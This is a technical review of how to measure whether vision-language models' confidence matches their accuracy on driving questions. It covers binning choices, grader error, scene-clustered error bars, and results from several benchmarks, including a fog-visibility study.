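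Bias in the estimated expected calibration error (ECE) can lead to a poor choice of recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared recalibration methods on ten image classifiers. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, while choosing by their own version of ECE did so for seven. Their version puts equal numbers of answers into each bin and adds bins until accuracy no longer rises steadily with confidence. More data also helps, but slowly. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, and the paper's upper bound on the bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes eight times as many questions.

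The choice of bins matters more when models state their confidence, because most replies use a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six text models and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. The same GPT-5.2 answers to exam questions gave an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with 20, and 0.051 with ten equal-size bins. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 20 instead, the difference in ECE between equal-width and equal-size bins fell below 0.01.

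The simplest remedy for stated confidence is to give each distinct number its own group, as in the example of models A and B, and to show how many answers each group contains. Dai and Wang's models used only 15 to 28 different values, although the rarely used ones still need pooling. Token probabilities are harder to group because almost every answer has its own value. Dimitriadis and colleagues sort such answers by confidence and merge neighbors wherever a higher confidence goes with a lower accuracy, until accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so the bins are determined by the data. Their test case was 86 rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, whose reliability diagram changed drastically between nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins. *V-ECE* (2026) uses no bins and instead fits a smooth or flexible recalibration function, which should be fitted on different answers from the ones being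 tested.

### Deciding which answers are right

All three scores require knowing whether each answer is correct, and free-text answers need a grader to decide that. Mammen and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade answers to their nuScenes-QA questions. Any mistakes the grader makes affect the calibration figure as if the driving model had made them.

Suppose a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones grades the recalibrated model B, whose true ECE is 0. Among the answers at 0.90 confidence, the grader marks 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82% as right. Among those at 0.40, it marks 42% as right. The measured ECE is 0.056, and the model appears overconfident on its most reliable answers. The same grader would mark 10% of the answers wrong for a model that was always right and always certain.

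A tester can correct this if people also grade a sample of the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the grader by its sensitivity, the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The corrected accuracy is:

(measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the top group, this gives (0.82 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.90, the true value. The error bar should account for the limited size of both the test set and the human-graded sample.

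A single correction for grader error may not be enough, because *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results become biased or unstable when a grader is better on some parts of a test than on others. This is a concern for calibration if the grader is more lenient toward answers that sound sure, so the tester should remove any stated confidence before grading and check the grader's error rates separately at high and low confidence. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also found that applying one correction to two models can reverse which of them looks better, with an error bar that makes the wrong result look certain.

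For numeric answers, Mammen and colleagues use STRIDE-QA's limits and accept a distance within 25% of the true value and a heading within 10 degrees. If a pedestrian is 20 meters away, any answer from 15 to 25 meters counts as correct. Measured calibration depends on this limit. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to each of 100 distance estimates, and 60 are within 25% of the true value but only 30 are within 10%. Its ECE is 0 with the 25% limit and 0.30 with the 10% limit. The prompt should therefore state the limit before requesting a confidence score.

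Token probabilities need adjusting as well. If a model gives 0.15 to each of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 meters, its chosen number has a probability of only 0.15, even though the model puts 0.75 on answers close to 20. Confidence should therefore be scored as the total probability of all numbers within the tolerance of the model's answer. A symmetric tolerance also treats 15 and 25 meters as equally good when the true distance is 20, but a car that overestimates the distance to a pedestrian will brake too late. A test for braking decisions would be better if it scored overestimates separately.

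### Groups hidden in the average

A model can be well calibrated on average and badly calibrated on the questions that matter most. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.80 to 900 answers about vehicles, of which 85% are right, and to 100 answers about pedestrians, of which 35% are right. Overall accuracy is 80%, so ECE is 0, but confidence is 45 percentage points too high for pedestrians. Xuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model. The stated confidence of o3 had an ECE of 0.037 on the image questions in IsoBench as a whole, but 0.088 on mathematics and 0.162 on games.

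"No" answers should get the same check. If a model answers "Is anyone about to cross?" 1,000 times with 0.90 confidence, and is right on 95% of its 800 "yes" answers but only 70% of its 200 "no" answers, it is again perfectly calibrated overall. But 30% of its "no" answers are wrong despite their 0.90 confidence, and these errors would let a car drive on when someone is about to cross.

The tester has to split the results by the model's answer rather than the true answer, because splitting by the true answer makes even a perfectly calibrated model look badly miscalibrated. For example, a model might answer "yes" with 0.80 confidence when asked whether someone is about to cross, and be right 80% of the time. Those answers are all right in scenes where someone was about to cross and all wrong in the others, so the model would look underconfident in the first group and far too confident in the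 second. The tester can also split by lighting, weather or the type of object in the question because, like the model's answer, these could in principle be available to the car when it uses the answer.

Calibration is hard to measure in small groups of questions. A test of 1,000 questions may contain only 40 about pedestrians at night, or four per bin with ten bins, and an ECE from so few answers is mostly noise. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy across all 40 is more reliable, but an accuracy near 80% would still have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Testers should also choose the groups before they see the results, because about one in 20 well-calibrated groups will look miscalibrated by chance at the usual 95% level.

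### Error bars from scenes

Driving datasets look large, so it is easy to overlook how few independent samples they contain. nuScenes-QA has more than 13 questions for each moment, and neighboring moments in a drive show nearly the same view. A model that misreads a red light in one frame will probably misread it in the next, so ten such errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The size of the problem depends on how alike the answers within a scene are. *GYROval* (2026) quotes the standard formula from survey statistics, the design effect:

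1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of questions per scene, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same scene. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) uses a main test set of 2,830 questions from 38 scenes, or about 74 per scene. These would be as informative as about 340 independent questions if ρ were only 0.1, and as 38 if ρ were 1.

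For scores that are simple averages over questions, such as accuracy and the Brier score, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the standard error corrected for clustering. Apart from a small adjustment, it amounts to subtracting the overall mean from each question's score, adding these differences within each cluster, squaring each total, summing the squares, taking the square root and dividing by the number of questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one.

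ECE and AUROC aren't simple averages, so resampling, also known as the bootstrap, is more practical. *PlanContext* (2026), a benchmark of driving decisions, uses it with 5,911 scenes. Applied to calibration, the procedure is:

1. Group all answers by scene, with their confidences and outcomes.
2. Draw scenes at random until there are as many as in the original set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some scenes will appear twice or more and others not at all.
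3. Pool every answer from the drawn scenes, counting a scene's answers twice if it came up twice, and calculate ECE, the Brier score and AUROC on the pool.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 values of each score and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Suppose model B's 100 questions come from ten scenes with ten questions each, and one night scene contains ten wrong answers, all at 0.85 confidence. If we resample whole scenes, about 35% of the draws leave that scene out, and their ECE averages roughly 0.14, compared with roughly 0.28 for draws that include it twice. Resampling single questions would almost never remove or double all ten errors together, so the resulting interval would be much too narrow.

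To compare two models, the tester scores both on the same drawn scenes in each round and records the difference. Difficult scenes affect both models, so their effect on the difference largely cancels out. *PlanContext* ranks 23 models this way. From second to seventh place, the interval for the difference between each model and the next includes zero.

ECE can't go below 0, and resampling adds further chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an interval that lies above 0. Model A's measured ECE of 0 would be at the bottom of its interval. It is fairer to compare a model's measured ECE with the values it would get if it were calibrated, which can be simulated by keeping its confidences and randomly marking each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues use this method to draw bands around the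 diagonal of a reliability diagram, but their bands assume independent cases and would be too narrow for neighboring frames.

Even separate scenes may overlap if they come from one drive. *Language2Drive* (2026) therefore resamples whole recordings from NAVSIM, a driving dataset, but its test set has only 19. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that formula-based error estimates are too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, and resampling can't add roads or weather missing from all 19 recordings. The smallest test sets provide even weaker evidence. One set in Mammen and colleagues' study has 50 questions, and Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on it rose from 42% to 50%, a difference of four answers, when they added artificial glare. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal-approximation error bars for sets with fewer than a few hundred questions.

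## Measured calibration on driving questions

Two studies directly measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on road scenes. *AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) asked six models whether they were sure of their answers. Almost two years later, Mammen and colleagues calculated ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for five newer models on clean and degraded images. In both studies, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy for most models, although the scores in *AutoTrust* partly hide this.

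### Asking a model whether it is sure

*AutoTrust* is a benchmark that covers privacy, fairness and resistance to attack as well as uncertainty. Its uncertainty test uses 12,090 yes/no and multiple-choice questions, each about a single front-camera image, drawn from 6,018 scenes in five datasets. NuScenes-QA, NuScenes-MQA and DriveLM-NuScenes contain scenes from the United States and Singapore; LingoQA's are from the United Kingdom, and CoVLA-mini's are from Japan.

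Four of the models had training on driving data: DriveLM-Agent, DriveLM-Challenge, Dolphins and EM-VLM4AD, which range from 0.7 to 9 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6, are general models. After each answer, the researchers asked, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question?" They counted the reply as sure or unsure and calculated two scores:

Uncertainty accuracy = (right and sure + wrong and unsure) / all answers

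Overconfidence ratio = wrong and sure / all answers

The ratio divides by all answers, not just the wrong ones, so it depends heavily on a model's accuracy. LLaVA-v1.6 had high confidence in nearly every answer on both DriveLM-NuScenes and NuScenes-QA. Its ratio was higher on NuScenes-QA (56%) than on DriveLM-NuScenes (26%) only because it made more mistakes there.

A worse flaw of uncertainty accuracy is that a model that doubts every answer scores higher the more questions it gets wrong. None of its answers are both right and sure, so its uncertainty accuracy equals its error rate. Its overconfidence ratio is 0 because it is never sure. On DriveLM-NuScenes, EM-VLM4AD answered only 20% of the questions correctly but had an uncertainty accuracy of 80% because it doubted all its answers. GPT-4o-mini answered 79% correctly and scored 65%.

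A fairer baseline is to give the same reply every time. Always saying "sure" would score the model's accuracy, and always saying "unsure" would score its error rate, so a useful self-assessment has to beat the higher of the two. The published averages are also enough to calculate how often each model was right when it was sure and when it was unsure. For GPT-4o-mini, correct answers it was unsure about make up 100 − 53.3 − 28.0 = 18.7% of the total, and the other shares follow by subtraction. The "constant reply" column and the last two columns below come from similar arithmetic and do not appear in *AutoTrust*.

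| Model | Accuracy | Uncertainty accuracy | Better constant reply | Overconfidence ratio | Right when sure | Right when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% | 45.5% | 54% | Almost never unsure |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1% | 53.3% | 56.1% | 28.0% | 57% | 54% |
| Dolphins | 51.1% | 56.7% | 51.1% | 33.6% | 55% | 39% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 46.9% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 28.7% | 59% | 19% |
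| DriveLM-Challenge | 35.5% | 71.2% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 86% | 30% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 32.9% | 52.7% | 67.1% | 28.7% | 33% | 33% |

Hua and colleagues note that the driving models' uncertainty accuracy is well above their ordinary accuracy, and conclude that these models tend to lack confidence in their wrong answers. This holds for DriveLM-Agent, which was right only 19% of the time when it expressed doubt, but not for EM-VLM4AD, which was right equally often whether or not it expressed doubt. A model that is usually wrong will have a higher uncertainty accuracy than ordinary accuracy even if it expresses doubt at random.

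GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty was almost as uninformative. On NuScenes-MQA, its uncertain answers were correct more often (72%) than its confident ones (63%). The text of *AutoTrust* describes GPT-4o-mini as the most overconfident model, with a ratio of about 45%, but the results table gives that figure to LLaVA-v1.6. The table must be right on this point, because the ratio is the share of answers that were both wrong and confident, and only 44% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were wrong.

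DriveLM-Challenge has the highest uncertainty accuracy and an overconfidence ratio near 0, which the researchers attribute to extreme caution. It was confident in only about 9% of its answers overall, so a car that used only those would get almost no help from the model. Its confidence varied widely between datasets. On NuScenes-MQA it was confident in none of its answers. On DriveLM-NuScenes it was confident in 63% and right on 97% of those, but the researchers had fine-tuned it on that dataset's training split. DriveLM-Agent, which had the same training data, also did well on DriveLM-NuScenes, but on LingoQA's British scenes it was confident in 93% of its answers and right on just over half of those. A carmaker could therefore get a misleadingly good result by testing a model's self-assessment on scenes that resemble its training data.

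Even with better scoring, a "yes" or "no" doesn't show how confident the model is. A model that is 60% confident and one that is 99% confident would give the same reply, so these data are not enough to calculate an ECE or set a stricter threshold for more dangerous questions. The test also used only one wording, and a question that begins "Are you sure" could prompt a model to back down from a correct answer.

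### Stated percentages on traffic questions

Published results on models' stated confidence for road scenes alone are hard to find. The closest come from *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,548 multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese. The questions cover seven subjects, including Vietnam's driving test, and the model receives each one as a single image containing the text, the options and the picture. After a model chose an option, the researchers asked it in a second turn for its confidence between 0 and 1.

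GPT-4.1's average stated confidence was 97%, and its ECE was 0.48. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 93% with an ECE of 0.34, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 76% with an ECE of 0.28. The reasoning model o3 had the lowest ECE, 0.18, but unlike the others it was underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 57%, while it answered about 74% of the questions correctly. A car that used only answers with at least 80% confidence would discard many of o3's correct answers.

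These figures pool all seven subjects, so they don't show how well calibrated the models are on driving questions. GPT-4.1 averaged 52% across the subjects but got 66% of the driving questions right. If it was as confident on those as on the rest, its stated confidence was about 31 points too high there, which is bad but much better than the pooled gap. The models may also have stated lower confidence on some subjects than on others. Dang and colleagues could settle this by splitting their calibration results by subject, as they do for accuracy.

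Some developers have started to use stated confidence for driving without such a test. In *Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give a language model a written description of a traffic scene, without images, and sample several proposed actions. A second call rates each proposal's chance of being correct from 0.0 to 1.0. A program then adds up the confidences of the proposals for each action and divides each sum by the total for all proposals. The results are training targets for a small model that can run in the car.

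This division removes the overall level of confidence. If all five proposals are to slow down, each with a confidence of 0.4, slowing down gets 2.0 / 2.0, or 100%. Yao and colleagues write that their training method preserves the calibration of the confidence estimates, but the method can only make the small model imitate its training targets, which may be miscalibrated. They report high success rates in nuPlan, a driving simulation benchmark, but a system can drive well there with miscalibrated probabilities if its planner mostly follows the top-ranked action.

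In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of self-report on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh. They told three open models not to invent crossings, lane markings or signals, and asked them to flag any scene that might lead a model to do so. Human annotators had marked 324 of the scenes as likely to lead to unsupported visual claims, but the models flagged almost none of these. The flags concern the scene and not a particular answer, so a missing flag doesn't prove that the model made something up. Still, a developer could not rely on these models to warn that a scene might lead them to invent details.

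### Five newer models on four datasets

Mammen and colleagues chose models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer because a car has limited time and computing power. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general models. DriveFusionQA-4B is a VLM fine-tuned on driving questions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B is a VLA that mainly plans paths but can also answer questions in text.

The researchers used 1,000 questions each from DrivingVQA and the STRIDE-QA test set, 1,117 from NuScenes-QA-mini, and all 50 from Open Spatial Reasoning, a multiple-choice test of 3D reasoning from a single camera. Depending on the dataset, the model sees single pictures, several camera views of one moment, or consecutive frames. The models answered the nuScenes questions in free text instead of choosing from the fixed answer set.

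The paper computes AUROC from VAUQ, the vision-aware score described earlier, but doesn't specify which confidence it used for ECE and the Brier score, though it was probably token probabilities. The models did not state their confidence in words and could not abstain, so the results only indicate how trustworthy a confidence computed from outside the model would be.

The researchers applied four corruptions separately to every clean image. Each pixel has a brightness I from 0 to 255 in each color channel, and I′ is the brightness after corruption.

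**Glare** adds a bright spot at a random place:

I′ = clip(I + α × 255 × exp(−d² / 2r²), 0, 255)

Here d is the pixel's distance from the center of the spot, r is between 150 and 300 pixels, α is between 1.0 and 1.5, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 255. At the center, the formula adds at least 255, which turns even a black pixel white. At a distance of r, it adds 155 to 232.

**Fog** mixes the image with a smooth random pattern M, whose values run from 0 to 1:

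I′ = (1 − α) × I + α × 255 × M

With α between 0.4 and 0.8, the image keeps 20% to 60% of its local contrast. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but this pattern does not depend on distance, so it can obscure a pedestrian just ahead and leave a distant traffic light fairly clear.

**Motion blur** replaces each pixel with the average of 15 to 34 neighboring pixels in its row. If a red lamp is 10 pixels wide and the average covers 30, at most a third of the pixels in each average come from the lamp.

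**Lens occlusion** strongly blurs the image inside two to four randomly placed ellipses, much as drops or dirt on the lens would.

Because the position and strength are random, the same corruption may erase the object the question is about in one image and miss it in the next. The model's confidence should fall only in the first case. The results average over both cases, so they can show whether calibration gets worse but not whether a model's confidence falls when the object is erased.

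### Clean images and glare

The table shows results for the three larger datasets, with the clean-image value first and the glare value second. All figures are percentages, so an ECE of 49.5 means 0.495.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC (VAUQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScenes-QA-mini | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| | Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
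| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| | DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| | Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |
| DrivingVQA | Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 → 56.4 | 21.5 → 19.8 | 53.6 → 54.6 |
| | Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 → 54.7 | 19.5 → 20.2 | 55.1 → 52.3 |
| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 → 52.8 | 21.9 → 21.4 | 51.3 → 52.4 |
| | DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 → 50.9 | 13.5 → 12.3 | 49.0 → 48.7 |
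| | Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5 → 45.0 | 24.0 → 24.4 | 56.6 → 56.1 |
| STRIDE-QA | Qwen3.5-9B | 18.1 → 15.9 | 53.1 → 55.4 | 51.1 → 49.3 |
| | Gemma4-E4B | 13.1 → 12.1 | 61.7 → 62.3 | 53.1 → 55.1 |
| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 11.7 → 12.8 | 39.5 → 38.3 | 33.6 → 37.1 |
| | DriveFusionQA-4B | 8.9 → 9.4 | 31.2 → 30.1 | 54.4 → 51.5 |
| | Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 9.5 → 8.6 | 56.6 → 52.0 | 53.0 → 52.3 |

Glare was the most damaging corruption on the nuScenes questions, which often ask the model to find, count or identify objects. It lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by almost 13 points and raised its ECE by almost 14. Accuracy plus ECE, the upper limit on average confidence, was 92% for Qwen3.5-9B on clean images and 93% under glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed while its accuracy fell by nearly a third. Gemma4-E4B shows the same pattern, with a sum of 93% both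 with and without glare. The other corruptions lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

On DrivingVQA, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. With 1,000 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, so most of these changes could be noise. The models may have worked out many answers from the wording and the rules of the road, with little use of the image. The random corruptions may also have missed the relevant sign or vehicle in many images. Either way, the stable accuracy is weak evidence that the models can interpret images with glare.

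VAUQ's AUROC on DrivingVQA was also close to chance for every model, from 49.0 to 56.6 on clean images. Discarding the answers with the worst VAUQ scores would have removed right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

On STRIDE-QA, LLaVA-OneVision-7B had an AUROC of 33.6 on clean images and between 34.7 and 41.0 under the four corruptions, far below the chance level of 50. It was usually less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. With about 117 right answers among the 1,000, the gap is too large to be due to chance unless answers within a scene are very strongly correlated. Discarding the model's least confident answers would therefore raise its error rate. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of about 66 on clean images, but a user would need labeled questions of the same kind to know to reverse it.

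The low AUROC values may come partly from how Mammen and colleagues set up VAUQ. They list a single α of 2.0 for everything, whereas Park and colleagues tuned this weight for each model and dataset. Tuning might raise some of the values, and the token probabilities used elsewhere might rank the same answers better. The results show that VAUQ with one setting doesn't transfer reliably to driving questions, but they don't show that the models have no useful confidence at all.

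Results on Open Spatial Reasoning are too noisy to add much. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had its best AUROC there, 74.2, and Alpamayo had 34.6. Alpamayo's accuracy of 28.9% isn't possible if all 50 questions were scored, since each would be worth 2 percentage points. Its percentages across the five conditions fit 44 to 47 scored answers, so the researchers seem to have dropped some of its replies.

### Worse than a constant

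The table shows how far each model's Brier score on clean images is above the a(1 − a) baseline, the score it would get by always stating its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence. These differences are calculated from the published results, and Mammen and colleagues don't make this comparison.

| Model | DrivingVQA | NuScenes-QA-mini | STRIDE-QA | Open Spatial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.046 | +0.231 | +0.285 | +0.077 |
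| Gemma4-E4B | +0.037 | +0.281 | +0.384 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.191 | +0.089 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | +0.022 | +0.044 | +0.100 | +0.309 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | +0.060 | +0.036 | +0.344 | +0.086 |

All 20 numbers are positive, so in every pairing of model and dataset, the model's confidence scored worse than a constant equal to its accuracy on the test questions. Any benefit from giving some answers higher confidence than others was smaller than the harm from confidence that was too high or too low overall. Nobody knows a model's accuracy on the test questions in advance, but a developer could estimate it from a few hundred labeled questions, and most of the gaps are too large for a small error in that estimate to change the result.

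The gaps between confidence and accuracy are widest on STRIDE-QA, where the models have to give distances and headings as numbers and got fewer than one in five right. Gemma4-E4B was right 13% of the time, with an ECE of 62 points. If the confidence came from token probabilities, part of the gap could arise because the wording of a reply can have a high probability even when the number in it does not.

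Training on driving data did not reliably improve calibration. DriveFusionQA-4B and Alpamayo had the two lowest ECEs on the nuScenes questions, and DriveFusionQA-4B also had the lowest on DrivingVQA and STRIDE-QA. But DriveFusionQA-4B had by far the highest ECE on Open Spatial Reasoning, at 54.6, and Alpamayo had the highest on DrivingVQA. They were the two least accurate models on every dataset except NuScenes-QA-mini, where Alpamayo was the most accurate and DriveFusionQA-4B the least.

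DriveFusionQA-4B's better ECE on the nuScenes questions seems to come from lower confidence overall, rather than from confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence can't exceed the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is 59% for DriveFusionQA-4B and 92% for Qwen3.5-9B. The lower confidence is still an improvement for a cautious designer. But the comparison doesn't show that driving data caused the difference, because the models also differ in size, design and original training. A proper test would compare DriveFusionQA-4B with the same model before its driving training.

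Alpamayo became less confident on degraded images in one case, STRIDE-QA. Its accuracy plus ECE fell from 66% on clean images to between 57% and 61% under the corruptions, while its accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Lower confidence was appropriate here, but the model still answered fewer than one in ten of these questions correctly.

### When accuracy improves but confidence doesn't

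Mammen and colleagues also tried to improve the models with Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), which uses a model's own attention to find the parts of the image relevant to the question, then gives them more weight. VEA works while the model is answering, so it needs no further training. For every model except Alpamayo, which used a separate implementation, they first ran a profiling step to choose which layers to use, at most about a tenth of the total.

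VEA's effect on accuracy depended on the model and the dataset. On clean images, Alpamayo gained 7.4 points on DrivingVQA and 8.0 on the nuScenes questions, and it kept most of these gains when the images were corrupted. Qwen3.5-9B gained 6.0 points on STRIDE-QA, and 8.6 under glare. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 4.0 points on the nuScenes questions, and Alpamayo lost 4.1 on STRIDE-QA. The researchers attribute Alpamayo's loss to the fact that VEA adds no information about motion, which many STRIDE-QA questions need. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.5-9B improved on the same questions.

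Alpamayo's accuracy improved on DrivingVQA, but its ECE, Brier score and AUROC all worsened, so its confidence was less trustworthy. On the same dataset, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B generally improved in both accuracy and calibration, while DriveFusionQA-4B gained little accuracy but its confidence estimates mostly improved. A developer who judged VEA by accuracy alone would consider Alpamayo its greatest success and might keep an existing confidence threshold, even though the same confidence score would no longer indicate the same likelihood of a correct answer.

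The gains on DrivingVQA are harder to interpret because the paper lists a limit of 512 tokens per answer for the VEA run on that dataset and 128 for the other runs. If the shorter limit cut off some answers before the model named its choice, the longer limit alone would have raised accuracy, and it could also have changed the confidence. This can't explain Alpamayo's gain on the nuScenes questions, where the paper lists no separate limit for VEA.

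VEA also delays each answer. On desktop graphics cards, the delay was generally less than a second, but it was about 1.3 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on STRIDE-QA. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 meters in 3 seconds, on top of the distance it covers while the model produces its answer.

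## Whether confidence falls when visibility does

Mammen and colleagues used random corruptions, which don't show whether a model's confidence falls as an object fades from view. A more direct test is to degrade one image in known steps and ask the model the same question at each step. Accuracy should fall toward chance. If confidence depends on what is visible, internal and stated confidence should fall too, and the model should abstain more often. With four options and nothing left to see, accuracy and confidence should both be about 25%.

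In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested whether five small open models become less confident as visibility falls. Accuracy collapsed over a narrow range of visibility, but four of the five models stayed confident.

### Fog measured in meters

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds whitish light of its own, and both effects grow with distance. Fauzan and Surya add fog to a photograph with the standard Koschmieder equation:

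I = J × t + B × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βz)

Here J is the brightness of a point in clear air, z is its distance from the camera, B is the brightness of the fog and I is the resulting brightness. The coefficient β sets how quickly the fog removes light, and t is the share of the point's light that reaches the camera.

Visibility, V, is the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. Since exp(−3.912) is 0.02, V = 3.912/β. At a visibility of 15.6 meters, β is 0.25 per meter, so 29% of the light from an object 5 meters away gets through, and 8% from an object 10 meters away.

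The 1,000 photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each contains a vehicle or another outdoor object, but they are not driving data. COCO doesn't record distances, so Fauzan and Surya estimated them with Depth Anything V2, a network that infers distance from a single picture. They did not verify its scale. The equation depends only on distance divided by visibility, so if every object were twice as far away as the network estimated, every visibility in the results would double.

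After adding the fog, the researchers drew a red box around one object and asked the model what it was, with four options. They used the clear photograph and eight levels of fog, halving the visibility each time from 250 meters to 1.95. At each level they recorded four things:

- **Answer:** the option to which the model gave the highest probability.
- **Internal confidence:** that option's share of the probability on all four.
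- **Stated confidence:** a number from 0 to 100 that the model wrote after its answer.
- **Abstention:** whether the model chose a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", when a separate prompt offered it.

The models have roughly two to five billion parameters. Three of them received all 1,000 images, but Gemma-4-E2B received only the first 600 and Qwen3-VL-4B the first 400.

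### Accuracy collapses while confidence stays high

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B in fog. The last column comes from a third prompt, which offered "I don't know" as the fifth option instead.

| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Abstains, "too unclear" | Abstains, "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
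| 250 m | 98% | 99% | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

To put a number on the delay, Fauzan and Surya define a blind-spot width:

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware)

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its value on clear photographs to chance. V_aware is the visibility at which confidence has fallen halfway to chance, or at which abstention has risen halfway to 100%. W is 0 if V_aware equals V_acc, and 1 if V_aware is a tenth of V_acc.

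For Qwen3-VL-2B, the halfway point between 99% and 25% is 62%. Accuracy fell to that value at 12.4 meters of visibility, between the 15.6-meter and 7.8-meter levels. Internal confidence never went below 80%, so it did not reach its halfway point of about 62%. The researchers therefore set V_aware to the end of the range, 1.95 meters. This makes W at least log₁₀(12.4 / 1.95), or 0.80, which corresponds to a roughly sixfold drop in visibility.

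| Model | Visibility at which accuracy is halfway to chance | Accuracy at 1.95 m | Internal confidence at 1.95 m | Stated confidence at 1.95 m | W for internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12.4 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | At least 0.80 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 14.1 m | 24% | 68% | 93% | At least 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 13.3 m | 29% | 79% | 100% | At least 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12.1 m | 31% | 84% | 61% | At least 0.79 |
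| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 15.9 m | 25% | 38% | Not readable | 0.07 |

The four lower bounds don't rank the models, because they depend on where the range of fog stopped.

On a plain gray image with only the red box, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 26% of the time with an average internal confidence of 82%, almost the same as in the thickest fog. The gray image contained no object, so the confidence there must reflect a preference for some answers that the question, the options or the box set off. This suggests that the confidence remaining in fog has the same source. In another control, the researchers asked each question about a different, clear photograph, and accuracy was between 25% and 29%. In a 200-image pilot, models had scored only 11% to 16% on the gray image, well below chance, which revealed a flaw in the pilot. For the main study, Fauzan and Surya selected the incorrect options so that each kind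 of object was about as likely to be an incorrect option as the right answer.

Internal confidence was still useful while the object was partly visible. For Qwen3-VL-2B, its AUROC was 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 meters, 0.89 at 15.6 meters and 0.53 at 1.95 meters. But a fixed threshold would have let many errors through. Fauzan and Surya found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in simulated clear ocean water, which absorbs much more red light than blue. They then pooled the fog and water answers at visibilities of 15.6 meters or less. Of the answers with an internal confidence of at least 90%, only 45% were right for Qwen3-VL-2B, 46% for Gemma-4-E2B and 50% for InternVL3.5-2B. About half of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers in this range reached that confidence.

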